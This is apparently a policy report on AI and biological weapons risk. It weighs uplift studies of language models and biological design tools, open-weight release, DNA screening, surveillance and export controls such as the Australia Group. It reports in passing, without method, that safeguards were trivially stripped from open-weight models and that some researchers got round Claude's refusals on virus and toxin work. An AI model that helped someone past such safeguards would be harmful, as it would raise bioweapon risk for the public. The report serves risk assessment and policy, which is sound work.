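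They give equal weight to finding outbreaks early. Ordinary tests look for one germ at a time, so they miss any that nobody thought to test for. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect unexpected germs. Blair and Hague proposed using it on wastewater at airports and seaports, beginning with three airports at about £6 million a year for 30,000 samples at £200 each. They also wanted to sample sewers across the country for a national forecast of infectious disease, and to have a similar programme across NATO.

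Millett argued for routine surveillance on scientific grounds, telling the Science and Technology Committee that nobody can recognise an unusual germ, let alone a deliberate release, without knowing which germs normally circulate. He was disappointed that Britain had not kept up its investment in surveillance.

Some of that work has since resumed. The UK government reported in July 2026 that 18 NHS sites were setting up metagenomic testing for severe respiratory illness, with an average time to diagnosis of seven hours instead of two to three days. The government's new wastewater system covers 31 sites but tests for only 12 chosen pathogens, so it would probably miss an engineered virus unlike any of them. The hospital tests could detect such a virus, but only after people had fallen ill.

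Early detection limits the damage from any outbreak, whatever its cause, which gives it a strong political advantage. Natural outbreaks happen every year, so a minister who funds it will almost certainly see some benefit. But it does not prevent an attack, and a virus that spreads before symptoms appear may be in several countries by the time a hospital identifies it.

### How open biological tools help the defenders

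Opponents of controls on AI models also point out that people defending against disease use the models. The UK Health Security Agency uses biological AI tools in its surveillance work to examine drug resistance in tuberculosis and to predict which strains of bird flu might jump to people. It plans to expand this use as environmental surveillance develops.

The UK government described these tools without naming the models behind them or saying whether the public can download them. The agency may have built its own models or adapted open ones. Its work therefore shows that biological tools are useful for defence, but not whether releasing them openly helps defence.

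The Microsoft study is better evidence, since the team found the hole in screening with openly available tools. A company of Microsoft's size could have got access to restricted tools too, but a university group or a small DNA supplier would have found that harder. If more people test the defences, someone should find the holes sooner.

Protein design also has direct uses in an outbreak. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* (2026) describes designed proteins that capture a biological agent so that a test can detect it, and others that attach to the surface of a virus and might become treatments. Some groups have already made proteins that attach to influenza or the virus that causes Covid-19. The bioengineer in War on the Rocks reports that about one in a thousand such designs worked in 2022 and about half did by 2025. A small team can now make progress that would once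 have taken far more staff and money. Attackers could use the same improvement, but many more people are working on treatments.

Open-weight models have a further advantage for a health agency, which can run them on its own computers. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that organisations can use these models without relying on another company. This helps an agency protect patient samples and keep using the model in an emergency, when a foreign host might be overloaded or withdraw the service.

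These benefits are a strong reason not to ban biological tools, but a weaker reason to publish all of them. The UK Health Security Agency and most vaccine laboratories would pass any vetting that NTI has proposed, though small groups in poorer countries might not.

### RAND's nine measures

In a plan published in August 2026, RAND (2026) rejected the choice between controls on models and controls on materials. Guerra and her colleagues followed an attacker through each step from first idea to finished weapon, and asked which kinds of attacker each safeguard would stop. They focused on the worst cases, which Guerra described on a podcast from RAND (2026) as events at least ten times the scale of the Covid-19 pandemic, and settled on nine measures.

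| Aim | Measures | What they involve |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to information and AI tools | 3 | Include safeguards for open models, and managed access to sensitive AI systems |
| Restrict access to materials | 1 | Wider checks on products and customers |
| Detect misuse | 2 | Monitoring AI use as it happens; sharing warning signs among companies, agencies and governments |
| Deter attacks | 3 | Early warning, attribution and rapid response to outbreaks |

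The main argument for having so many defences is that attackers differ. Someone working alone with little money might give up if they cannot get the information or the DNA. A state with a weapons programme can make its own DNA and train its own models, so model refusals and DNA screening would not hold it back for long. The prospect of other governments quickly identifying the source of an attack and containing the outbreak might deter it, because it would then risk retaliation for little gain. Deterrence works much less well on a terrorist who wants to be identified or expects to die.

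The two detection measures are for attackers who get round the barriers. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which reprints RAND's summary, such an attacker might question several chatbots, contact several DNA suppliers and buy equipment elsewhere. Each company would see something ambiguous, and only someone with all the information would recognise the pattern. No company can set up the necessary information sharing alone. It would also require companies to give governments information about customers who have mostly done nothing wrong, which many scientists will resist.

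Adding barriers helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three barriers stops seven attackers in ten. Fewer than three attackers in a hundred get past all of them if the failures are unrelated, but thirty do if the same skilled people get past every barrier. The real number is somewhere between the two, and AI may be raising it. Guerra lists help with evading biosecurity controls among the main risks of AI, and the Microsoft team showed that open biological tools can weaken DNA screening. A government that relied on screening alone would therefore depend on a barrier that unrestricted tools are making less effective.

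Open weights also weaken some of RAND's own measures. Nobody can monitor a downloaded model, and Guerra's team found it trivial and cheap to remove the safeguards from the open-weight models it tested. Most of the protection against someone using a downloaded model therefore has to come from DNA screening, surveillance and the threat of being caught.

Guerra told Axios that open biological tools and data worry her more than those of drug companies, which already keep theirs private. She wants tiered access to the most sensitive datasets and large public projects to produce the data that medicine needs. The RAND team expects some of the nine measures to take years to build and test, and several to lose their effect if the United States acts alone. It wants governments to start before the danger is undeniable. Even if they do, the open tools that the Global Risk Index rated Red will have circulated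 for years before most of these defences exist.

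## How much AI models help someone trying to make a biological weapon

Whether any of these restrictions is justified depends first on uplift, meaning how much AI models add to what an attacker could do with a search engine. If they add little, checks on DNA orders and early detection of outbreaks provide most of the protection, and limits on models mainly get in the way of scientists. If they add a lot, withholding the most capable models could be worth the damage to research.

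Researchers have mostly measured how much closed language models help. The models do very well on written tests, often better than specialists, but the one large trial in a real laboratory found a much smaller effect. Much of the disagreement is about which of these results better predicts how much models would help a real attacker.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest trial so far of whether language models help beginners do laboratory work. The trial ran for eight weeks in summer 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the main methods. A statistician randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions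 in a fully equipped laboratory and received safety training but no other teaching. The staff set goals and left them to work out the methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus used in place of a dangerous one. All the models were closed and came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers, which filter dangerous requests and answers, were off.

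The team had decided in advance to judge the models by how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. About 69% of the people with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. The team also tracked 22 smaller steps across the tasks, and for 21 of them, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the model group than in the other group.

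The models were weakest at helping people assemble DNA. They often gave people the wrong sequences and materials, so although the model group asked for supplies sooner, it was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Help with growing cells is of little use to someone who then gets stuck on the DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show people what to do with their hands.

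### What the trial can rule out

The team had expected a much clearer result. They also asked biologists and experienced forecasters to predict how many people would complete the core tasks.

| | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Research team's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Experts and forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

So few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models doubled the odds of finishing, a trial like theirs would detect the effect only about 36% of the time.

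They therefore did a second analysis after seeing the results, combining all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that language models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If ten beginners in a hundred would manage a task with the internet alone, an estimated 14 would manage it with a language model, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 26.

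That range includes a small hindrance, no effect and a large benefit, so it shows neither that chatbots are harmless nor that they have made beginners dangerous. It does make very large effects unlikely, at least for beginners using the models of mid-2025. Active Site, which ran the trial, takes a similar view in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, reporting "some confidence there was not a large effect" and signs of modest help.

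The same analysis put the effect on the three core tasks together at about 1.3 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. That is less than the nearly threefold increase that would result if each of three steps became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, because the models did little for the hardest steps.

The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. Beginners working alone would probably succeed less often than the participants did, with or without AI.

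One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, says the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The co-author also warns that a trial can understate what a model can do outside the trial. For instance, about 40% of the people with models never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could have examined it. Other companies can also take months to build products that make a model easier to use.

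### Bad advice or inexperienced hands

The trial is less reassuring if the beginners failed because of the models' mistakes, since newer models make fewer. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, re-examined the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. It also indicates that the 2026 models gave more accurate advice than those of mid-2025.

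Better advice should help, though a beginner with perfect instructions can still contaminate the cells. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, so any estimate of the improvement is a guess.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also for SecureBio, think that people overestimate how much inexperience protects against misuse. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory work, they argue that the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic skills. The trial gives them some support. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard, because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the participants who had only the internet managed it. But over 90% of the same group failed to complete the core tasks, even though someone else had equipped and stocked the laboratory.

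### Tests on a computer

The usual evidence that language models are dangerous comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Experts wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists several statements, and a full answer selects all the true ones and no false ones. OpenAI's closed model o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties.

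The experts scored only about 22%, but the test doesn't measure how well virologists solve problems at work, where they can try things, look at the results and ask a colleague. A high score shows that a model knows a lot about laboratory problems, but not that a beginner could describe a problem well enough to get the right answer, or carry out that answer. Scores from different developers may not be comparable. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers only the 107 questions without images, out of 279, and warns against treating the result as a score on the whole test.

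*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether beginners could use this knowledge. The study gave 57 novices eight sets of biological problems on a computer. Ten had no scientific background and answered written questions over two months, sometimes with language models and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most did one long task, either with models or without. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. The main models were closed, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, but participants could also use others.

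Models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% with the internet and 28% with models, while experts scored 22%. Novices with models also beat experts on a similar test about human pathogens, but scored lower than experts on one about molecular biology.

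The comparison with experts favours the novices, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI, whereas the novices had ample time. The written tests also depended on ten people, some participants had worked on testing AI models before, and participants inevitably knew which group they were in.

On one long virology exercise, participants scored about the same with language models (53%) as without them (58%). Zhang and colleagues suspect that giving everyone the scientific paper behind the exercise removed most of the models' advantage. The result is uncertain because they also accidentally left out part of the instructions. If their explanation is right, much of the help a language model gives a beginner is finding the right source and explaining it, which is still useful to an attacker who doesn't know which paper to look for.

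On many of the tests, the models alone did better than the novices who used them. On the molecular biology test, for example, a model alone scored 49% and the novices with models scored 25%. The novices must have discarded many good answers. Uplift could therefore grow as people learn when to trust the models, even if the models don't improve.

Zhang and colleagues also report that about 90% of the participants with access to models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. This may be partly because some of the questions leave out openly hazardous material, so models had less to refuse.

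### What AISI found

The British government's evidence comes mainly from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which summarises two years of tests on more than 30 leading models. AISI tested some open models, but it does not name the models behind its biology results, so outsiders cannot tell which of those results apply to open models.

AISI asked models more than 280 open-ended biology questions. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38%, while the best models now score roughly 61%. On questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment, every leading model that AISI tests now beats the experts, and the best models score almost twice as high. Other AI models marked the answers, and AISI says that checking these automatic markers is still a large part of its work.

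To measure how much models help with planning, AISI also asked people without expertise to write instructions for a virology procedure. Those with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable set as those with the internet alone (interval 2.8 to 7.9). At that ratio, if one in five people wrote a workable set without a model, slightly more than half would do so with one. AISI tested some of the model-written instructions in a laboratory to check that its scoring was sensible.

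The interval is well above one, so this is clearer evidence of uplift than anything in the Massachusetts trial. But AISI measured whether people could write good instructions, while the trial measured whether they could do the work. Both results can be right, because people with good instructions can still fail to carry them out.

AISI has run laboratory studies and says that novices can succeed at difficult tasks when they have a language model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues looked for the same pattern among people growing cells and did not find it. AISI hasn't published the number of participants or the results of a comparison group, so it is hard to know how much weight to give its studies. More determined people might also use the model more and be more likely to succeed even without it. AISI planned regular editions of the report,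 but a second does not seem to have appeared.

### The sceptics

When *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* came out in 2024, scepticism was easy to defend because the published studies had found little or no uplift from language models. Those studies were small, however, and tested models that are now well out of date. Since then, models have overtaken experts on many written tests, and three of the largest companies have added safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model would help a novice. Hong and colleagues ran the kind of rigorous study that the 2024 review had asked for, and their result was closer to the sceptics' expectations than to those of most forecasters.

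Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, is among the scientists who still think chatbots have a relatively limited net effect on the present risk, according to enikos.gr's Greek account of a *New York Times* analysis. He thinks this could change as developers build models specifically for biological research.

Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, is more worried about organisations that already have laboratories and trained staff than about beginners. She says that AI amplifies the expertise they have but does not remove the need for it, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian report of a Guardian article. She thinks trials with beginners study the wrong people. METR's author also wants trials with expert teams, but expects them to be much harder to run, because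 there are fewer experts to recruit and success is difficult to define when the task is to do something new.

Some real cases fit her description. Digi24 reports that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which researchers in unnamed countries had tried to use Claude, its closed language model, for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins. Some got round the restrictions after Claude had refused. Legitimate laboratories run similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so the requests do not prove that anyone wanted a weapon, but they do show that skilled people think a chatbot is worth asking. No company would know if other laboratories had asked a downloaded model the same questions.

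### Viruses designed by biological tools

No study comparable to the Massachusetts trial exists for biological tools. The closest evidence is an experiment in which researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo 1 and the fully open Evo 2 to design bacteriophages. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that 16 of the designs became working viruses that infected and killed the bacterium *E. coli*. The success rate was about 5%, which implies that the team tried around 300 designs.

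The experiment showed that a biological tool can write a complete genome, whose parts all have to work together. That is fast progress from the simple proteins described in Sandbrink's 2023 paper, and it makes the concern about future tools more reasonable.

It did not show that the same tools could design a virus that infects people. Evo 2's developers left such viruses out of its training data. Users can partly undo that exclusion, but nobody has publicly shown that this is enough to design a working human pathogen.

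The researchers found their 16 successes by making hundreds of designs and seeing which ones killed bacteria in a dish, which is safe and fairly cheap. Someone working on a human virus would need much more secure facilities to do the same without infecting themselves. They would also have no direct way to find out how a design spreads between people, short of releasing it.

The researchers were experts, and the experiment had no comparison group working without the tools, so it did not measure uplift either. It shows what a skilled team can now do, which is a reason to watch skilled teams more closely, but it does not show whether a beginner could run the tools at all.

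### Agents that run biological tools

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, addressed this problem in a July 2026 brief on AI agents that can use biological design tools on someone's behalf. An agent could make up for the lack of programming skill and scientific knowledge that Halstead described as obstacles for novices. It can also install the tool, prepare the data and try again after a poor result, so the user might never see the tool.

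Agents could also help with DNA assembly, which beginners in the Massachusetts trial struggled with partly because the chatbots made errors with genetic sequences. Hong and colleagues note that newer biology-specific systems make significantly fewer of these errors.

By late 2025, AI agents in AISI's tests could find and download genetic sequences from online databases after receiving only general instructions. AISI thought they might cut a design job from weeks to days, but they still could not complete the whole design without errors, such as putting pieces in the wrong order.

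Some warnings go well beyond the evidence. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* says there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a weapons project by itself, buying the materials or doing unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous organism. It warns instead that agents could remove obstacles for people who already have bad intentions.

Current tests don't measure how much a chatbot and a biological design tool help when used together. Virology questions test what a language model knows, and the Global Risk Index rates biological tools separately. The user's skill also matters less with an AI agent, because novices in Zhang's study often did worse than the models they were using, and an agent makes most decisions without the user.

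When people use open biological tools through a closed AI agent, the company that runs the agent can see a dangerous project and stop it. This check will work only as long as open language models, which nobody can monitor, are noticeably worse at running the tools.

### How far results from closed models apply to open ones

How much open language models help someone trying to make a biological weapon depends on how far they are behind the best closed models. AISI's 2025 report put the gap at four to eight months. The lower figure came from a general index of mathematics, coding, languages and reasoning, and the higher one from METR's measure of how long a software or research task a model can complete. AISI suggests the figures may differ because developers of open models concentrate on popular tests, which would make their models look better than they are, or because open models do worse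 on long tasks. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated a gap of about four months.

None of these measures was designed to test how well a model helps with laboratory biology, and there seems to be no published estimate of the gap in biology alone. That gap could be larger than the general one if an open model's developer filtered hazardous biology out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did in an experiment. It could also be smaller, because anyone can train an open model further on biological data, while a closed model's developer decides what further training to allow.

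The results of the Massachusetts trial probably apply to open models fairly well in one respect, because Hong and colleagues ran it with the safety classifiers off, which is roughly the position of someone who has downloaded a model and removed its safeguards. But the trial used models from the summer of 2025. At a lag of four to eight months behind closed models, open models would have caught up with most of those by early 2026, around the time Hong and colleagues published. The strongest open models at the end of 2026 are probably closer to the closed models of spring or summer 2026, and nobody has published a laboratory trial of those.

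Closed models can therefore give early warning of what open models will soon do, but only if researchers test them quickly. The trial's last session was in August 2025, and the results came out six months later, in February 2026. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running. METR's author suggests running a trial about twice a year and says the main obstacle is finding good staff, since the first trial cost only $1.9 million.

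The same author thinks it can be reasonable to release a closed model before a trial is finished. If the trial then shows that the model is more dangerous than expected, the company can strengthen its safeguards, and a few months of extra risk may be tolerable. This reasoning does not apply to releases that nobody can reverse, such as open weights. A developer who wants to publish weights therefore needs better evidence beforehand, even if the model is no more capable than a closed one already on sale.

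### The International AI Safety Report

The most authoritative review of the evidence is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. It covers general-purpose AI, mostly language models, but also discusses biological AI tools.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that models have become much better at the relevant tasks, but that the evidence that this helps people in practice is mixed. Their strongest evidence of uplift was an Anthropic study in which the company's closed models, without their safeguards, substantially helped people with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. They also cite older studies that found small effects or none. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier uplift studies often had only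 eight to ten participants.

They thought controlled studies and new tests suggested that AI models help substantially more than the internet alone, but said larger studies were needed to confirm this. The trial by Hong and colleagues came out the same month, too late for them to include. It was larger but did not confirm a substantial effect on laboratory work, though it was too small to rule one out. Their conclusion that the evidence is mixed holds up well after this trial, but their suggestion of substantial help now looks better supported for planning than for laboratory work.

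Bengio and colleagues also explain why better evidence is slow to emerge. A study of how AI helps people make real weapons could break national laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers use harmless substitutes and have to guess how well the results apply to real weapons. Governments keep some relevant data secret, particularly data about states that might use AI in a weapons programme. Developers withhold some results because publishing them could help an attacker.

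The report is not fully independent of the British advisers. AISI provided its secretariat, and the writing group included Richard Moulange of CLTR and Stephen Casper, who worked on the data-filtering experiment. But the writers had full control over the content, and the reviewers included Meta and Hugging Face, which have a strong interest in open models. Reviewers with such different interests would probably have objected to a stronger claim in either direction, which makes the report's uncertainty more convincing.

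Bengio and colleagues describe a dilemma for governments: acting early could establish rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence could leave people exposed. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each dealt with this dilemma by adding safeguards to at least one new closed model before they knew whether it was dangerous. Those safeguards would not remain effective if the models were released openly.

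Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations. They say governments face a difficult choice between restricting biological tools and supporting their development, because the tools are dual-use and most are already open.

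## Whether one country's restrictions work when models cross borders

Even if open models give an attacker a lot of help, a restriction in one country achieves little when the attacker can download an equivalent made in another. Climate economists call this leakage. If one country taxes its steelmakers' carbon emissions, some production moves to countries without the tax, and the world's emissions fall by less than that country's own. Leakage could be faster for open weights, because it is easier to send a file across a border than to move steel production.

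The objection is serious for the UK, which has strong universities but only a small share of the world's AI industry. It applies much more to some of the controls advisers have proposed than to others.

### Why limits on release leak

The best open-weight language models are Chinese, according to The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026), an essay on American policy. Leading Western companies tend to keep their strongest models closed, and even Meta, long the main Western advocate of open release, did so. A British ban on publishing language model weights would therefore leave an attacker with almost the same choice of models.

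Removing a model from a website doesn't help much either. Jack Goldsmith, who works on AI governance at the University of Technology Sydney, discusses this problem in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*. People share model weights on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, often under pseudonyms, and nobody can search the whole internet for every source. If a government made one site delete a model, anyone with a copy could upload it to a site in another country.

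The Global Risk Index has the best published figures on where developers of biological tools work. Its 57 finalists came from 24 countries and its full list of tools from 76 countries, but these totals don't show how many tools each country made. An even split would give each of the 24 countries two or three finalists. The UK, where Google DeepMind developed AlphaFold, probably has more, but even if it had ten, the other 47 would be outside the reach of British law.

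The number of British tools matters less than whether foreign ones can replace them. Withholding a British tool that does something dangerous well protects nobody if several foreign tools already do the same job. If it is the only such tool, withholding it protects people until someone abroad builds another. Most biological tools are cheap to train, so another group could often build a replacement quickly once it had the method and the data.

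A British group that has to withhold its weights may lose citations and collaborators to a foreign group that publishes. The harm to British research would be greater if the law also stopped people in Britain from downloading foreign models, because scientists would lose access to them while attackers ignored the ban.

A country that gave up open models would also depend more on closed ones, which a foreign government can cut off. In June 2026 President Trump told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models, citing national security. G7 leaders then discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to American models, according to *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

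### What one country can still control

Advisers who favour national action reply that a government has authority over much more than the models its citizens download. It funds research, regulates universities and can set rules for organisations that hold biological data and companies that make DNA. Some of these controls are easier to evade across borders than others.

Conditions on research grants are about as easy to get around as a ban on release, because both affect only tools made in the country that imposes them. But grant conditions are cheaper and easier to limit to the few projects that matter. A funder could ask one group to withhold one tool without writing a law that covers every biologist in the country.

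Controls on data should work better across borders than controls on models. If a British laboratory is the only one to have measured how changes to a virus alter its behaviour, a foreign developer can't download those measurements from a mirror site and would have to repeat the experiments. The protection ends if scientists in another country make the same measurements and publish them, so it depends on how many laboratories can do the work.

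Customers can avoid a country's checks on DNA orders by buying from abroad. A Bloomberg report, reprinted in The Straits Times as *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*, noted that British rules can have only a limited effect unless other major centres of gene synthesis also act. Even so, a physical order gives the authorities more to trace than a download does, because it needs a seller, a payment and a delivery address.

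The other reply is that countries copy each other's rules. Many governments outside the Australia Group, which coordinates export controls, use its lists of sensitive goods in their own law. In 2025 Albania and Montenegro formally declared that they would follow the Group's rules, the first countries to do so since Kazakhstan in 2015. Standards can therefore spread well beyond the countries that write them, though the pace of these declarations suggests that this can take a long time. A small country usually gives up very little by adopting a list of laboratory equipment, but China would give up much more by adopting a British rule on open language models.

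All 76 countries could also use the leakage argument, each saying that its own tools are a small part of the total, and then none of them would restrict anything. Governments had the same problem with exports of chemicals and laboratory equipment, where a country that refused a sale might only lose the business to a competitor. They dealt with it by agreeing common rules.

### The Australia Group

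Export control is the obvious way to apply common rules across borders. A government lists sensitive goods, and companies must apply for a licence to export them. Officials check who the buyer is and what the item is for, and refuse the licence if they suspect a weapons programme.

The Australia Group has coordinated these controls for chemical and biological weapons since 1985. Its members are the European Union and 42 countries, including the UK and the United States but not China. The Group is informal, and each government decides for itself whether to grant a licence. But members are expected to refuse one when they think the buyer might use a listed item in a weapons programme, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Update to the Australia Group's Common Control List*. In *The Australia Group at 40* (2025), a paper for an EU network of think tanks, Kolja Brockmann calls the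 Group's lists de facto international standards but adds that the Group faces renewed criticism.

The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) lists eleven kinds of equipment, including large fermenters, freeze-dryers, fittings for high-containment laboratories, and automated machines that make continuous stretches of DNA or RNA more than 500 bases long. Separate rules cover software and technology.

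The list has only one software entry, which covers programs designed for the listed DNA machines that can design and build "functional genetic elements from digital sequence data". The Group adopted this control in May 2021, and the US government put it into American law that October, according to Visual Compliance (2021), a company that sells export-control software. So the Group can add software to its list, and members can act on the change within months. But because the entry is limited to software designed for the listed machines, it does not appear to cover a biological tool that proposes new proteins and has no connection to a DNA machine, however capable the tool is.

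"Technology" means the specific information someone needs to develop, produce or use a product, and the controls apply to it if it is directly associated with a listed pathogen, toxin or piece of equipment. A government might argue that a model trained on a listed pathogen qualifies, but that would be hard to argue for a general model of proteins. Model weights also fit awkwardly into either the technology or the software category. The Group defines software as programs, which are sequences of instructions, whereas weights are numbers that a program reads.

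Most of these controls no longer apply once a model's weights are published. Under the list, "Controls on 'technology' do not apply to information 'in the public domain'", and software in the public domain is also exempt. The Group counts something as being in the public domain if its owner has made it available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", even if it is copyrighted. A model that anyone may download and pass on meets this definition, so the present list does not cover freely published weights, whether for biological tools or language models.

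If the Group ever added AI models to the list, the exemption would also burden careful developers more than careless ones. Suppose a British university follows NTI's advice and sends a medium-risk tool to a vetted scientist abroad, on terms that forbid sharing. The university would need an export licence because the tool would not be in the public domain. A university that put the same tool on a public website could argue that it needed no licence.

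A government could try to close this gap by treating the first upload as an export, since the definition covers only material that someone "has" already made available. The list does not specify whether a first upload counts, so the answer would depend on national law. Unlike with a licence for a fermenter, officials would have no buyer to check and would be deciding whether anyone in the world may have the model. Most scientists would resist giving an export-control office that decision about publication.

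Changing the definition would cause similar problems. The definition protects scientific papers as well as software, so a narrower one might restrict ordinary research. The Group could instead control more of the equipment and materials that an attacker needs after using a model. Its method suits these items because they have sellers and buyers.

The UK government reported in July 2026 that it had presented papers to the Group on AI risks and on biosurveillance, to help members understand how new technology affects the controls. Its summary does not mention open models. The government also plans to support further controls on toxins, equipment and technologies in the following year.

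Australia Group members discussed AI at their annual meeting in Paris in June 2026 and "noted both its benefits and risks", according to the chair's statement (Australia Group, 2026). They also discussed controls on intangible transfers, meaning knowledge that people send electronically or pass on in person. The chair reported nothing about open weights. *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response*, an article in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, recommends that the Group prioritise its work on AI.

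### The G7, the Convention and the OECD

The UK has also raised biological risks in other forums, but none of them has published a proposal on open models.

The G7 set up its working group on bioweapons after the UK proposed it. The group's task is to address modern threats and advances in technology, and to find practical steps to reinforce the ban on biological weapons. The government's description does not mention open biological tools, but would allow the group to discuss them. In August 2025 the G7 Non-Proliferation Directors Group (2025), made up of senior officials, listed evolving biological threats and emerging technologies among the challenges to global security. The "trusted partners" scheme that G7 leaders discussed in 2026 concerned closed American models. The G7 is a good place to agree on rules for closed models, because many are made by American companies, which are subject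 to a member's law. It has much less influence over open models because China is not a member.

China, Russia and the United States all belong to the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, so its meetings bring together the governments that matter most. In 2022 the treaty's members set up a working group to strengthen it. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), from a news service that follows the treaty, lists seven topics for the group, including scientific and technological developments. Members are negotiating one permanent mechanism to review new science and another for international cooperation and assistance. The UK argued for the science mechanism in an informal paper on how the life sciences have changed since 1975.

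The Brazilian chair opened the August 2026 session of these talks by mentioning reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not seen in nature (CBW Events, 2026). In November Mariami Khotcholava of the UN's disarmament research institute argued in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (2026) that new measures must cover risks from AI. But the delegates in August were deciding how to organise scientific advice, and CBW Events' account of the session includes nothing on who may publish a model. If the members agree to create a review group, it could study open biological tools later.

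Members of the Biological Weapons Convention may not reach an agreement. By the end of August they had accepted 93.5% of the draft text, at least informally, and had five working days left in December to finish. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) quotes the Italian ambassador, who had presided over the 2022 conference, warning that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Richard Guthrie, the report's author, doubted that the 2027 review conference could then achieve much, because many members would not want to pay for four more years of talks. Individual delegates were already wondering whether another forum might work better, and Guthrie thought the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, would be an obvious choice.

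The OECD is drafting a recommendation to its member states on responsible innovation, which it expected to finish by the end of 2026. The UK government described the recommendation as covering synthetic biology, and the OECD now refers to "emerging biotechnologies". The UK helped host a workshop on the draft's content and helped fund the preparatory paper by Sarliève and García. OECD recommendations are not legally binding, but members are expected to make a serious effort to follow them.

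This recommendation seems unlikely to cover open weights in detail. The workshop covered laboratory safety, security, public participation and flexible regulation. The OECD warns in the preparatory paper that uneven regulation could create "weak links" in global biosecurity, which supports the case for common rules. A recommendation on DNA screening or research funding could strengthen those links among OECD members, which do not include China.

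### Proposals for cooperation between the United States and China

For open language models, a decision by the Chinese government would matter far more than a British one. The most direct proposal comes from unofficial talks, mainly about military AI, between American, Chinese and other experts, including some from the UK. INHR, a non-profit with a Geneva office, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, run the talks. A working group on biology met in Geneva, Shanghai and online from 2024 through 2025.

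INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* covers both general-purpose models and biological tools. The working group asks governments to compare the benefits and risks of different ways to release a model, including full open release, and to consider when to regulate open models with dangerous abilities, for instance by limiting access to the code, data or weights. It gives the example of limiting open access to the weights of certain models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. Bloomfield and colleagues later proposed a similar limit in *Science*.

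Fifteen organisations endorsed the recommendations, including Tianjin University's biosafety centre, a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Johns Hopkins University's health security centre and IBBIS. No government endorsed them, and the participants spoke for themselves. The recommendations ask governments to "consider" limits, so a government could still decide against one. Still, the endorsements show that some Chinese institutions are willing to discuss limits on open weights in public. Governments could start with the working group's easier requests, such as each naming a contact and sharing information about threats.

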